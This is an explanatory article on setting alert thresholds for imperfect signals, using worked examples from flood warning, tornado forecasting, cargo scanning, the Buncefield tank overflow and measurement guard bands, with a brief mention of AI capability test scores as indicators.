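# Alert thresholds on noisy, stale and estimated signals

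## What an alert threshold is and how its signal goes wrong

An alert threshold is a value that triggers an action when a measurement passes it. For example, a flood office issues a warning, a valve closes on a fuel pipeline, or a company holds back an artificial intelligence (AI) model it had planned to release. Weather services, hospitals, chemical plants and computer security teams all use alert thresholds. Thresholds let people work out in advance, with time to think, when they should act, so that when time is short they only have to compare two numbers.

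People care about the *true state*, such as the real height of the water. The weak point of an alert is its *indicator*, the reading, score or estimate that stands for the true state. The *limit* is the value of the true state at which harm begins or someone has to act. The *trigger* is the value of the indicator at which the alert goes off. In a sensible design, the trigger and the limit usually differ.

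For a town behind an embankment 4.0 m high, the true state is the water level at the embankment, and the limit is 4.0 m, where the river comes over the top. The indicator is the reading that a river gauge sends to the flood office. If the office warns at a reading of 3.7 m, that reading is the trigger. The 0.3 m between trigger and limit is the *margin*, which has to cover gauge errors and the time people need to get out. In a fuel tank, the true state is the fuel level, the limit is the brim, the indicator is the level shown on the control room display, and the trigger is the displayed level at which an alarm sounds.

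An AI test score fits the same scheme less well. The true state is what the model can do, such as how much it could help an untrained person break into a company's network. The limit is the degree of help at which serious harm becomes likely. The indicator is the percentage of test tasks that the model solves, and the trigger is the score at which the developer has promised to act. A river's level and the height of its embankment are both measured in metres, and anyone can check the level with a pole. Capability can't be measured directly, and a test score and a degree of help don't share a unit, so even the size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

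### Four outcomes, and two figures with one abbreviation

Suppose the flood office looks at the gauge at noon and has to decide whether to warn of a flood that evening. If it warns and the flood comes, that is a *hit*. A flood without a warning is a *miss*, and a warning without a flood is a *false alarm*. No warning and no flood makes a *correct silence*, which forecasters call a correct rejection or correct negative. Counts of the four outcomes give the usual measures:

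- detection rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)
- false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits)
- base rate = (hits + misses) ÷ all cases

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alert. The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that turn out to be false. Their names are similar, but their values can differ greatly. In the 1880s, Sergeant John Finley forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) gives the tally. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, uses a made-up year of daily rain forecasts as a teaching example. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a hypothetical scanner that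 looks for explosives in air cargo.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Base rate | False alarm rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 28 | 23 | 72 | 2,680 | 1.8% | 2.6% | 72% |
| CAWCR's rain forecasts | 82 | 23 | 38 | 222 | 29% | 15% | 32% |
| Cazares's cargo scanner | 90 | 10 | 500 | 9,500 | 1% | 5% | 85% |

Finley did far better than the rain forecaster on the false alarm rate but far worse on the false alarm ratio, since 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were wrong. Both figures are correct. Tornadoes are so rare that nearly every case Finley looked at had none, and his false alarm rate is low because its denominator includes 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. The ratio is closer to what people experience when they have to take shelter, because they don't count the times he correctly forecast no tornado.

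The quiet cases also make the most natural measure, the share of forecasts that were right, misleading. Finley claimed 96.6%, but Stephenson recounts that a critic named Gilbert pointed out in 1884 that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Finley still did much better than chance. His 100 forecasts caught 28 of the 51 tornado cases, while 100 scattered at random would have caught about 2. Some of his false alarms may have been hits, because the record used to score him was itself based on observations that could miss tornadoes. He forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as were reported, and Stephenson thinks the most likely reason is the thin network of observers.

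Writers often confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio, partly because both are abbreviated FAR. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, gave the "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three warnings in four were false alarms. That figure is the ratio. A rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters had issued a warning on about three quarters of the occasions when no tornado came. The correction to that paper, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), reports that 10 of 26 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals used the terms against their accepted definitions. It recommends "probability of false detection" for the rate and "probability of false alarm" for the ratio. But radar texts such as GlobalSpec's *Detection and False-Alarm Probabilities* already use "probability of false alarm"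 for the rate. Cazares does the same, and lists "false alarm rate" with a third meaning, the number of false alarms per unit of time, area or distance. It is worth asking for the formula before relying on a figure with any of these names.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Cazares's scanner is a good detector by most ordinary standards. It catches 90% of the explosives and wrongly stops only 5% of the harmless items. Even so, 500 of its 590 alerts are false, because 5% of 10,000 harmless items is a much larger number than 90% of 100 dangerous ones. For a base rate *p*, a detection rate *H* and a false alarm rate *F*, Bayes' theorem gives:

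false alarm ratio = *F*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*F*(1 − *p*) + *Hp*]

With the same scanner, the share of alerts that are false depends on how many of the items are dangerous. If half are dangerous, about 5% of the alerts are false. That share rises to 33% when one item in ten is dangerous, 85% at one in a hundred, and 98% at one in a thousand. At one in a hundred, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of the alerts to be real.

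Cazares suggests a cheaper solution, which is to use a second, more expensive scanner to examine only the 590 items that the first one stopped. The base rate among those items is 15% instead of 1%, so 88 of the second scanner's 108 alerts are real, even though its false alarm rate of 4% is hardly better than the first scanner's. The second scanner misses two explosives that the first one caught.

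The ratio matters because operators who hear mostly false alarms may stop listening. Cazares cites the 1987 Iraqi attack on an American warship off Bahrain, which killed 37 sailors. Someone had switched off an audible alarm because its frequent beeping bothered him, and the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning came up. It is less clear whether the public reacts to weather warnings in the same way, and *False alarms and close calls* questions the common belief that it does.

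### Noise, bias, staleness and estimation

Error rates measure how often a detector is wrong, but not why. The cause matters because fixing one fault can leave another untouched. CAWCR acknowledges that forecasters mostly ignore errors in their observations, which is acceptable while those errors are much smaller than the forecast errors. Observation errors matter more for an alert threshold because, when the true state is close to the trigger, even a small error can determine whether there is an alert.

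For a gauge, three of the faults fit in one line:

reading now = true state at the time of measurement + bias + noise

*Random noise* is error that changes from one reading to the next and averages out to zero, such as the error from waves slapping against the gauge. If the river stands at 3.6 m, just under the trigger of 3.7 m, and the noise has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.1 m, about 16% of readings will be above the trigger. With a reading every 15 minutes, about 15 readings a day will raise an alert even though the river level has not changed, and the alert will switch on and off repeatedly. At a true level of 3.8 m, the same noise will put about 16% of readings below the trigger, so they will miss the crossing.

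*Bias* is error that stays the same from one reading to the next. If the gauge has slipped on its mounting and reads 0.2 m low, a trigger set at 3.7 m goes off only when the water reaches 3.9 m, and two thirds of the margin is lost. If the gauge reads 0.2 m high, the office warns at 3.5 m and issues more false alarms. The readings of a biased gauge can agree closely with one another, and averaging them doesn't remove the bias. Finding the error requires a comparison with something outside the gauge, such as a painted scale on a bridge pier.

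*Staleness* is error caused by the age of a reading, which is the time between taking the measurement and acting on it. The error is roughly the age multiplied by the speed at which the true state is changing. If the river is rising by 0.5 m an hour and the reading is half an hour old, the display lags by 0.25 m. The water is already at 3.95 m when the display reaches 3.7 m, so the alert comes late. When the level is steady, the same delay causes no error, so it can go unnoticed for years. When the river is falling, an old reading keeps the alert on after the danger has passed.

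*Estimation error* arises when a figure comes from a model or a proxy because nobody measures the true state. Hydrologists often estimate a river's flow by measuring its level and reading the flow off a curve fitted to earlier measurements. If a flood has since deepened the river bed, every figure from that curve will be off in the same direction, however good the gauge. More readings of the same kind do not help, because they share the error. The problem is severe in AI test scores. If the tasks leave out a skill that a real attack would need, all scores on that test share the resulting error, and ten repeat runs that agree show only that the noise is small.

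An estimate can be noisy as well. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) examines the case of UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefit. A model uses the events in a claim so far to estimate the probability that the claimant is receiving money they are not entitled to, and an alarm goes off when that probability is high enough. The predictions can fluctuate as new events come in, which itself causes false alarms.

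### A stuck gauge

More than one of the four faults can occur at once. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' 2011 account, reports that the tank's gauge failed at 03:05. The display froze while the tank kept filling. Three alarms depended on that gauge, and none could sound because their triggers were all above the frozen reading. The supervisors habitually relied on the alarms. A separate high-level switch, which should have closed the pipeline valves, also failed. By 05:37 petrol was spilling out of the roof vents. The vapour exploded soon after 06:00 and injured more than 40 people.

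A check for noise would have found nothing wrong with that gauge, since each reading matched the one before. But the reading was stale, because it showed the tank's level at 03:05 and was two and a half hours old when the petrol overflowed. It was also biased, because its error was always on the low side. The Competent Authority gives two flow rates for the pipeline that night. Even at the lower one, 550 cubic metres an hour, the gap between the reading and the true level would have reached about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity.

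A slow gauge would have set off the alarms late, but a frozen one never sets them off, because its reading keeps getting older and no new one replaces it. The display can still look current if the screen keeps refreshing the same number.

The best clue that the gauge had stuck was that the level stayed still while a pipeline was filling the tank. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm on that mismatch, but the supervisors at Buncefield had no display of this pipeline's flow to compare with the level. They knew the gauge could stick. It had done so 14 times since the end of August, and they had often freed it by winding it up to the top and letting it settle, but nobody established why it stuck.

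### Two overlapping curves

The obvious remedy after a miss is to lower the threshold, and after a run of false alarms, to raise it. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on uncertain evidence, explains why neither change makes the system better at telling danger from safety. *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes by Heeger at New York University, explains this using a radiologist who looks for tumours in scans, and the same reasoning applies to the flood office.

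Suppose that noon readings average 2.5 m on days that end dry and 3.5 m on days that end in a flood. They scatter around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, partly because of gauge error and partly because some rain has yet to reach the river. The two curves overlap, so a reading of 3.1 m can come before a dry evening or a flood. The trigger is a vertical line across both curves. The detection rate is the share of the flood curve to the right of the line, and the false alarm rate is the share of the dry curve to the right. With the trigger at 3.0 m, the office detects 84% of floods and has a false alarm rate of 16%. Lowering it to 2.5 m raises detection to 98% but triggers a warning on half of all dry days. Raising it to 3.5 m cuts the false alarm rate to 2% but misses half of the floods.

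Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia article with the same title as Heeger's notes, gives an example of how easily this misleads. Two people try to pick out faces that they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones; for the other the figures are 98% and 50%. Their memories are equally good, because both results fit curves for old and new faces that lie about two standard deviations apart, but the second person is more willing to say yes. Averaged over old and new faces, however, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, which makes the first person's memory seem better.

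The distance between the curves divided by their spread is called *d′* (d-prime). For the flood office it is 1.0 m ÷ 0.5 m, or 2, wherever the trigger is set. Raising *d′* makes it possible to reduce misses and false alarms together. If the office corrected its noon reading for rain that had already fallen upstream, and this halved the spread to 0.25 m, *d′* would be 4. With the trigger still at 3.0 m, the detection rate would rise from 84% to 98% and the false alarm rate would fall from 16% to 2%.

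The picture also shows which faults can be corrected by moving the trigger. A constant bias shifts both curves sideways by the same amount, so moving the trigger by that amount corrects it, provided that someone knows about the bias. Noise widens the curves. Staleness pulls the flood curve towards the dry one, because an old reading from a rising river was taken when the river was calmer. An estimation error that is larger in dangerous cases than in harmless ones can also bring the curves together. Moving the trigger can't restore the separation lost to noise, staleness or this kind of estimation error.

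The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, shows a signal's false alarm rate (along the bottom) and detection rate (up the side) at every possible trigger. Lowering the trigger moves the result along the curve from the lower left corner, where no alert ever goes off, to the upper right, where everything sets one off. A worthless signal gives a straight diagonal line between those corners. The better the signal, the further the curve bows towards the upper left corner, where every flood brings a warning and no dry day does.

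Even a good ROC curve does not account for the base rate. If one day in a hundred ends in a flood, about 95% of the flood office's warnings at 3.0 m are false with the original signal, and about 70% with the improved one. The curve also does not determine where to set the threshold, which depends on how serious each kind of error is. According to GlobalSpec, most radars operate at very low false alarm rates, near the lower left end of the curve. Heeger describes doctors who make different choices with the same training and the same scan. Some would rather order many needless biopsies than miss one tumour, while others order fewer because they think unnecessary surgery is the worse mistake.

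## Choosing how much evidence should trigger an alert

Two doctors can read the same scan differently and both be right if their mistakes have different consequences. Meteorologists use the *cost-loss model* to set a threshold based on such consequences. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather-forecasting system, credits the model to Thompson (1952). The model covers a single choice between responding and doing nothing, made before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

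### The cost-loss rule

Let *p* be the probability of the event, *C* the cost of responding, and *L* the loss that the response would avoid. Responding costs *C* whether or not the event comes. Doing nothing costs *L* if the event comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages *pL*. Responding is therefore cheaper on average when *C* < *pL*, or:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

The right-hand side is the *cost-loss ratio*. If a response costs 5 and would avoid a loss of 100, the flood office should respond once the chance of a flood passes 5%. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020) derive the same rule in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* for an organiser who may have to cancel an event because of bad weather. If cancelling costs more than the bad weather would, the ratio is above 1, so no forecast can justify cancelling.

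The threshold can also be calculated from the costs of the two errors. A false alarm wastes *C*. A miss costs *L* − *C* more than a timely response, because the response would itself have cost *C*. The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives language models decisions in this form. In one set, a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 500, so the threshold is 100 ÷ 600, or 1/6. Mistaking the 500 for *L* would give 1/5.

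Another easy mistake is to divide the cost of a warning by the total damage instead of the avoidable loss. Dale and Wicks (2013), in *Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts*, a guide for England's Environment Agency, work through a warning to 15 homes. The warning costs about £10,000, half of it spent by residents and businesses on protecting themselves. A flood would do about £500,000 of damage, but a warning less than eight hours ahead prevents only about 9% of that, or £45,000. The threshold is therefore £10,000 divided by £45,000, or 22%. Dividing by the total damage would have given 2%, and the office would have issued warnings far too readily. The threshold is 2% for a sluice gate that keeps the water out altogether, since closing it costs £6,000 and saves £300,000.

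A needless response can also cost more than a useful one, as when a company blocks an innocent customer's card and loses the customer. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues include this extra cost in their model. If the extra cost is *K*, the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*) ÷ (*L* + *K*), so an extra cost of 5 raises the 5% threshold to 9.5%.

The rule assumes that this is the only decision, that someone knows the losses, and that the response works as well as expected. It also assumes that the probability is trustworthy, meaning that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Dale and Wicks regard doubts about whether the probabilities are trustworthy as the main limitation of their methods. Where forecasts are unreliable, they suggest a safety factor, such as lowering a 20% threshold to 10%, though this causes more false alarms.

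### From a noisy reading to a decision

A gauge shows metres and the rule needs a probability. Bayes' theorem connects the two, and it is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a reading when a flood is coming divided by its probability when no flood is coming. Suppose that 1% of days end in a flood, a response costs 5 and the avoidable loss is 100. Before the reading, the odds of a flood are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. The alert threshold is 5 ÷ 100, or 5%, which corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 0.0526. To reach it, the reading must multiply the odds by 0.0526 ÷ 0.0101, so its likelihood ratio must be about 5.2.

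For the flood office's noon readings, which average 2.5 m on dry days and 3.5 m on flood days with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the likelihood ratio at a reading of *x* metres is *e* raised to the power 4(*x* − 3). It is 1 at 3.0 m, halfway between the averages, and reaches 5.2 at 3.41 m, which is where the office should set its trigger. Other base rates and costs move it:

| Chance of flood before the reading | Cost of response | Avoidable loss | Likelihood ratio needed | Trigger | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
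|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 5.2 | 3.41 m | 57% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 5 | 100 | 0.47 | 2.81 m | 92% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 53 | 3.99 m | 16% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 3.00 m | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 25 | 3.80 m | 27% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5 | 50 | 11 | 3.60 m | 42% | 1.4% |

If floods follow 1% of summer days and 10% of days in a wet winter, the trigger should be 0.6 m lower in the wet winter. The chance of a flood is then above 5% before anyone reads the gauge, so the office should warn unless the reading is low enough to bring that chance below 5%.

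The trigger in the first row is the cheapest way to use this gauge, even though it misses 43% of floods and about 86% of its warnings are false. Over 10,000 days with 100 floods, responses and unwarned floods together cost about 6,300, compared with 10,000 if the office never warned. A trigger of 3.0 m makes the two error rates equal but costs about 9,900, because the office pays for nearly 1,600 false alarms. A trigger of 2.5 m misses hardly any floods but costs about 25,500, so the town would be better off with no gauge.

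Forecasters often express such savings as *relative economic value*, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for the cheaper of two fixed policies, always responding or never responding. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, uses this measure and notes that a negative value means the forecast does worse than the fixed policy. The flood office's gauge has a value of 0.39 when a response costs 5 and 0.68, the highest it can reach, when a response costs 1. As *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) explains, a forecast is worth most to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Without a forecast, those users have no reason to prefer one fixed policy to the other.

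### Several alert levels

Many warning services have more than one level of alert. Dale and Wicks give each action its own threshold. For the Colne Barrier, which protects Colchester in Essex, they suggest early phone calls when 4% of forecasts exceed the flood level, and a formal check on staff availability at 12.5%.

Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, treat all the warning levels together. They list the loss for every combination of warning and weather, then issue the warning with the smallest expected loss, which is the sum of its losses weighted by the probability of each weather outcome. With one kind of warning and one kind of event, this reduces to the cost-loss rule.

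They tried the method on rainfall in Devon, in south-west England. The forecasts came from an *ensemble*, 51 runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions. A second model, fitted to the winter of 2012/13, converted the forecasts into probabilities for four bands of rainfall. They tested it on the winter of 2013/14, updating it as they went. They also made up two loss tables, one for a member of the public who receives the warnings and one for the forecaster who issues them. The four figures in each cell are the losses for rainfall under 18 mm, 18–25 mm, 25–30 mm and over 30 mm.

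| Warning | Loss to the end-user | Loss to the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 / 70 / 88 / 100 | 0 / 10 / 70 / 100 |
| Yellow | 4 / 38 / 46 / 52 | 20 / 0 / 10 / 70 |
| Amber | 12 / 28 / 31 / 34 | 50 / 10 / 0 / 10 |
| Red | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 70 / 40 / 20 / 0 |

The end-user pays for protection and damage, while the forecaster's loss is embarrassment, which is zero whenever the warning colour matches the rain. A red warning on a nearly dry day means a loss of 25 for the end-user and 70 for the forecaster.

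Suppose that more ensemble runs fall in the 25–30 mm band than in any other. The paper's counts then imply an 18% chance of less than 18 mm, 12% for 18–25 mm, 8% for 25–30 mm and 62% for more than 30 mm. The end-user's expected loss is about 29 for amber and 25 for red, so red is better. The forecaster's is about 16 for amber and 19 for red, so amber is better. They reach different decisions from the same forecast without either making a mistake. Across all forecasts, using the end-user's table leads to a red warning whenever the most common forecast is 20 mm or more, while using the forecaster's table never does.

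That "never" is partly due to the small amount of data. In the first winter, the most common forecast was 25–30 mm only four times, and more than 30 mm of rain fell each time. The model adds one to every count so that no outcome has an estimated probability of zero, and with only four cases this lowers the estimated chance of more than 30 mm to 62%. A longer record of equally good forecasts would have justified red warnings for the forecaster too.

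Economou and colleagues compared their warnings with those of the Met Office's "first-guess" tool, which drafts warnings for British forecasters, rather than with the warnings forecasters finally issued. The tool treats the share of ensemble runs that predict an event as its probability, and gives a red warning only if more than 60% of the runs predict the heaviest rain. It produced one red warning in the whole winter of 2013/14. Its warnings resembled those from the forecaster's table, and it gave fewer high-level warnings than the end-user's table. Economou and colleagues conclude that the tool may not suit risk-averse people.

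This conclusion depends on the end-user's loss table, which assumes that a red warning prevents all damage. In Dale and Wicks's example, a flood warning prevented 9% of the damage. If red warnings left most of the damage in place, the end-user would want fewer of them. The criticism of the tool's design is stronger because, according to the paper, no loss table would produce the tool's rule, so nobody can examine how it trades false alarms against misses. The paper also reports that the raw ensemble shares overstated the chance of the heaviest rain, and that correcting them reduced the end-user's losses.

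### Fixing the false alarm rate instead

In the cost-loss approach, error rates follow from the losses. *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, an earlier draft by Economou, Stephenson and colleagues with a slightly different table for a householder, calculates these rates. The false alarm rate was 1% for both the householder and the forecaster, but the householder's warnings missed 3% of the heaviest rain and the forecaster's missed 25%. (The draft is inconsistent about whether a yellow warning counts as a miss.) The draft suggests that the 25% may mean the forecaster's losses need revising.

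The office can also start by choosing the highest false alarm rate it can tolerate, then look for the rule that detects the most floods within that limit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out this rule in 1933. To build it, the office lists the readings that will trigger a warning, starting with those that have the highest likelihood ratio because they bring the most detections per false alarm, and stops adding readings when the false alarm rate reaches the limit. The result is a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, as in the Bayesian example, but the tolerable false alarm rate determines where it lies.

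If the flood office accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, its trigger is 3.66 m and it detects 37% of floods. To set that trigger, the office only needs to know how readings behave on dry days and that higher readings point to floods. It doesn't need a base rate, a record of past floods, or a price for each false alarm and missed flood. The method therefore suits cases where real events are too rare to count, or where an attacker can change how often they happen. It also suits a team with a fixed capacity. A 1% false alarm rate means three or four wasted call-outs a year, and a volunteer crew may know that it can manage four even if it can't put a price on each one.

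A fixed false alarm rate ignores changes in the risk of flooding. If 1% of days end in a flood, a reading at the 3.66 m threshold means a 12.5% chance of flooding, so the office is acting as if a response prevents losses of eight times its cost. In a wet spell when 10% of days end in a flood, the same reading means a 61% chance. Even at 3.6 m, a flood would be more likely than not, but the office would not issue an alert. Anyone who fixes a false alarm rate should work out the cost-loss ratio it implies and ask whether they would defend it.

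Some researchers count both kinds of error without specifying how bad each one is. *Defining critical thresholds for ensemble flood forecasting and warning* looks for a threshold number of ensemble runs that keeps false alarms and misses low while gaining lead time. Adding the two counts would implicitly treat a false alarm as being as bad as a miss, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

### Losses without prices, and users who disagree

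Critics of the cost-loss rule object that nobody can put a price on a death or on months in temporary housing. Dale and Wicks multiply household damage by 2.6 to roughly cover everything else, including businesses, infrastructure and deaths. They take that factor from the 2007 English floods. PreventionWeb's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a newer model of hurricane forecasts that includes injuries, evacuations and the long-term cost of lost trust. Such estimates can be too imprecise to settle a decision. For the Thames Barrier, Dale and Wicks's thresholds range from 16% to 50%, depending on the level at which homes in west London start to flood and on the allowance for error.

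Every alert threshold implies a ratio between the cost of acting and the loss that acting would avoid, even if nobody has set one explicitly. An office that evacuates at a 10% probability is treating the avoidable loss as ten times the cost of evacuating. It may be easier to ask people for the probability directly, as Dale and Wicks suggest: how likely would a flood have to be before they wanted a warning? A community's answer is its cost-loss ratio.

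The right threshold will differ between users. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) points out that if the forecast chance of rain is 10%, users whose ratio of cost to avoidable loss is below 10% should act and the rest should not. Where users can act separately, the forecaster can publish the probability and let them choose, or send each user a warning based on their own losses, as Economou and colleagues propose. A siren reaches everyone at once, so its threshold has to be based on the total cost and total avoidable loss, and it will sound too often for some people and not often enough for others.

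A better forecast doesn't help every user. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) compared the costs of protecting against heat under two weather models. When the danger level was 36 °C, the costs were identical in many parts of central Europe, because temperatures there were too low for either model's forecasts to trigger protection.

Losses also change over time. *When to issue a flood warning* (2014) notes that people and property move in and out of danger while a flood develops, and a festival on a riverside field can lower the right threshold for a weekend. One event can also worsen the next, and repeated false alarms may reduce trust. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds both effects to the model and finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on the assumptions about compounding losses. The cost-loss rule can account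 for these changes if someone updates *C* and *L* and recalculates the threshold, instead of leaving it fixed for years.

Irreversible harm is a harder objection to the rule, because minimising average loss is little comfort if one miss destroys the town. The flood office can enter a larger loss, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.5% and the trigger to 2.83 m, at which the office warns on about a quarter of dry days. An infinite loss would lower the threshold to zero, and the town would have to evacuate permanently. Capping the miss rate avoids having to put a number on the loss, but a cap of 1% requires a trigger of 2.34 m and a warning on 63% of dry days. With this gauge, no threshold gives near-certain protection without frequent false alarms, so the town needs a better signal or a cheaper response.

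### The option to wait

The simple rule also leaves out the possibility of waiting for another reading. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, argue that this is a mistake for hurricanes, because forecasts improve as the storm approaches. Jewson and colleagues extend the rule to an organiser who can cancel Saturday's event cheaply on Thursday, or on Friday at a higher price but with a better forecast. The expected cost of waiting is:

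*q* × (cost of responding later) + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *L*

Here *q* is the chance that the next forecast will justify a response, and *r* is the chance that the event will still happen if that forecast doesn't justify one. Waiting makes sense when this total is less than the cost of responding now.

Suppose the chance of a flood is 10%, a response costs 5 now or 8 later, and the avoidable loss is 100. Under the simple rule, the office would respond at once, because 10% is twice the 5% threshold. But if the next reading has a 20% chance of raising the probability to 46% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 1%, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 100, or 2.4, less than half the cost of acting now. Waiting is better as long as the later response costs less than 21. If the next reading could move the probability only to 14% or 9%, the office would respond in either case, because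 both are above the later threshold of 8%, so waiting would only raise the cost from 5 to 8.

The probability of a flood is the same in both cases, so the office can't decide from it alone. The office also needs to know how much the next reading is likely to change that probability, and few forecasts include this information. In *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021) tested the extended rule on real temperature forecasts. It led to better decisions than three simpler schemes in most settings.

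A later response may achieve less even if it costs the same. For example, UWV, the Dutch benefits agency, can't always recover money it has paid out. Even so, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues found that delaying alarms lowered net costs in their tests, because the fluctuating predictions had time to settle. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the loss from delay as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later, given the same evidence. Waiting for a new reading is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds that loss.

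Officials often have to decide on hurricane evacuations 48 to 72 hours ahead. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, studied American forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that, in some regions, every six hours cut from the time needed to evacuate could reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. A town that can evacuate faster can therefore wait longer for a better forecast.

If a forecast made two days before an event passes the threshold for closing a barrier, Dale and Wicks suggest that the operators could wait until a day or one tide before the event, and monitor more closely in the meantime.

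## Setting the margin for measurement error

Once the flood office has chosen the probability at which it will act, it has to find the corresponding gauge reading. Suppose it wants an alert as soon as there is a 10% chance that the river has already reached the top of the 4.00 m embankment. The trigger has to be lower than 4.00 m because the gauge can be wrong, and an *error budget* helps the office work out how much lower. The budget lists everything that can make the reading differ from the true level and gives the size of each error, here as a standard deviation.

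| Source of random error | Size |
|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.03 m |
| Rounding and transmission | 0.02 m |
| Waves | 0.05 m |
| Difference in water level between the gauge and the embankment | 0.08 m |

The four sizes add up to 0.18 m, but that total is too pessimistic, because the errors will rarely all be large and in the same direction. Independent random errors combine by *root sum of squares*:

√(0.03² + 0.02² + 0.05² + 0.08²) = 0.10 m

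In a bell curve, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The margin is therefore 1.28 × 0.10 m, or 0.13 m, and the trigger is 3.87 m. The margin covers measurement error but not the time people need to get out.

Squaring gives the largest error most of the weight. A perfect sensor would reduce the total only from 0.101 m to 0.096 m, while moving the gauge to the embankment would remove the last error and reduce the total to 0.06 m. The formula holds only if the errors are independent. If a strong wind both raises the waves and tilts the river's surface, the last two errors may rise and fall together. In the worst case they add directly, to 0.13 m, and the total becomes 0.135 m.

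The 3.87 m trigger also assumes that, before anyone read the gauge, levels slightly above and below 3.87 m were equally likely. But if the river varies over the year around 2.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a level of 3.8 m is more common than one of 3.9 m, so a reading of 3.87 m is more likely to be too high than too low. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the water has reached 4.00 m at that reading is then 3%, and the trigger for a 10% chance is 3.93 m. In a storm, however, when the last reading was 3.8 m and the river is rising, the yearly average is a poor guide to the present level, so it is more sensible, and more cautious, to treat nearby levels as equally likely.

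### A bias can use up the whole margin

If the gauge reads 0.15 m low, the water is at about 4.02 m when the display shows 3.87 m. The chance that the river has reached the top of the embankment is then 58% instead of 10%, because the 0.15 m bias is larger than the 0.13 m margin.

If the office knows about the bias, it can add 0.15 m to every reading or lower the trigger to 3.72 m. It shouldn't put the 0.15 m into the root sum of squares with the random errors. That would give a total of 0.18 m and a trigger of 3.77 m, at which the chance of an overflow is still 21%.

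A bias of unknown direction is harder to deal with. Suppose the office knows only that the gauge may have slipped by up to 0.05 m either way since the last survey. The safer approach is to add the full 0.05 m to the margin, which lowers the trigger to 3.82 m. Treating the slip as another random error is reasonable for a single reading from a gauge picked at random, but this town has one gauge, and if it reads 0.05 m low today, it will do so in every flood until someone surveys it again.

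### Guard bands

Specialists in measurement call the margin a *guard band*. Their main guidance on it is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies. The International Organization of Legal Metrology, which helps countries harmonise their rules for measuring instruments, reissued it as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guidance is for inspectors who measure an item and then accept or reject it. An alarm makes a similar choice, since staying silent amounts to accepting the water level as safe. Wrongly accepting an item corresponds to a miss, and wrongly rejecting one to a false alarm. (Confusingly, OIML notes that a wrong acceptance is also known as a "false positive", a term that in alarm work means a false alarm.)

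With no guard band, an item measured exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. A common rule sets the guard band at two standard deviations of the measurement error. An item measured exactly at the trigger then has a 2.3% chance of being wrongly accepted, and any other accepted item has a lower chance. For the flood gauge, this rule gives a trigger of 3.80 m. OIML assumes that known biases have already been corrected.

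When acting needlessly is worse than failing to act, the guard band goes on the other side of the limit. In one of OIML's examples, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit, and their radar has an error of 2%. They should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above.

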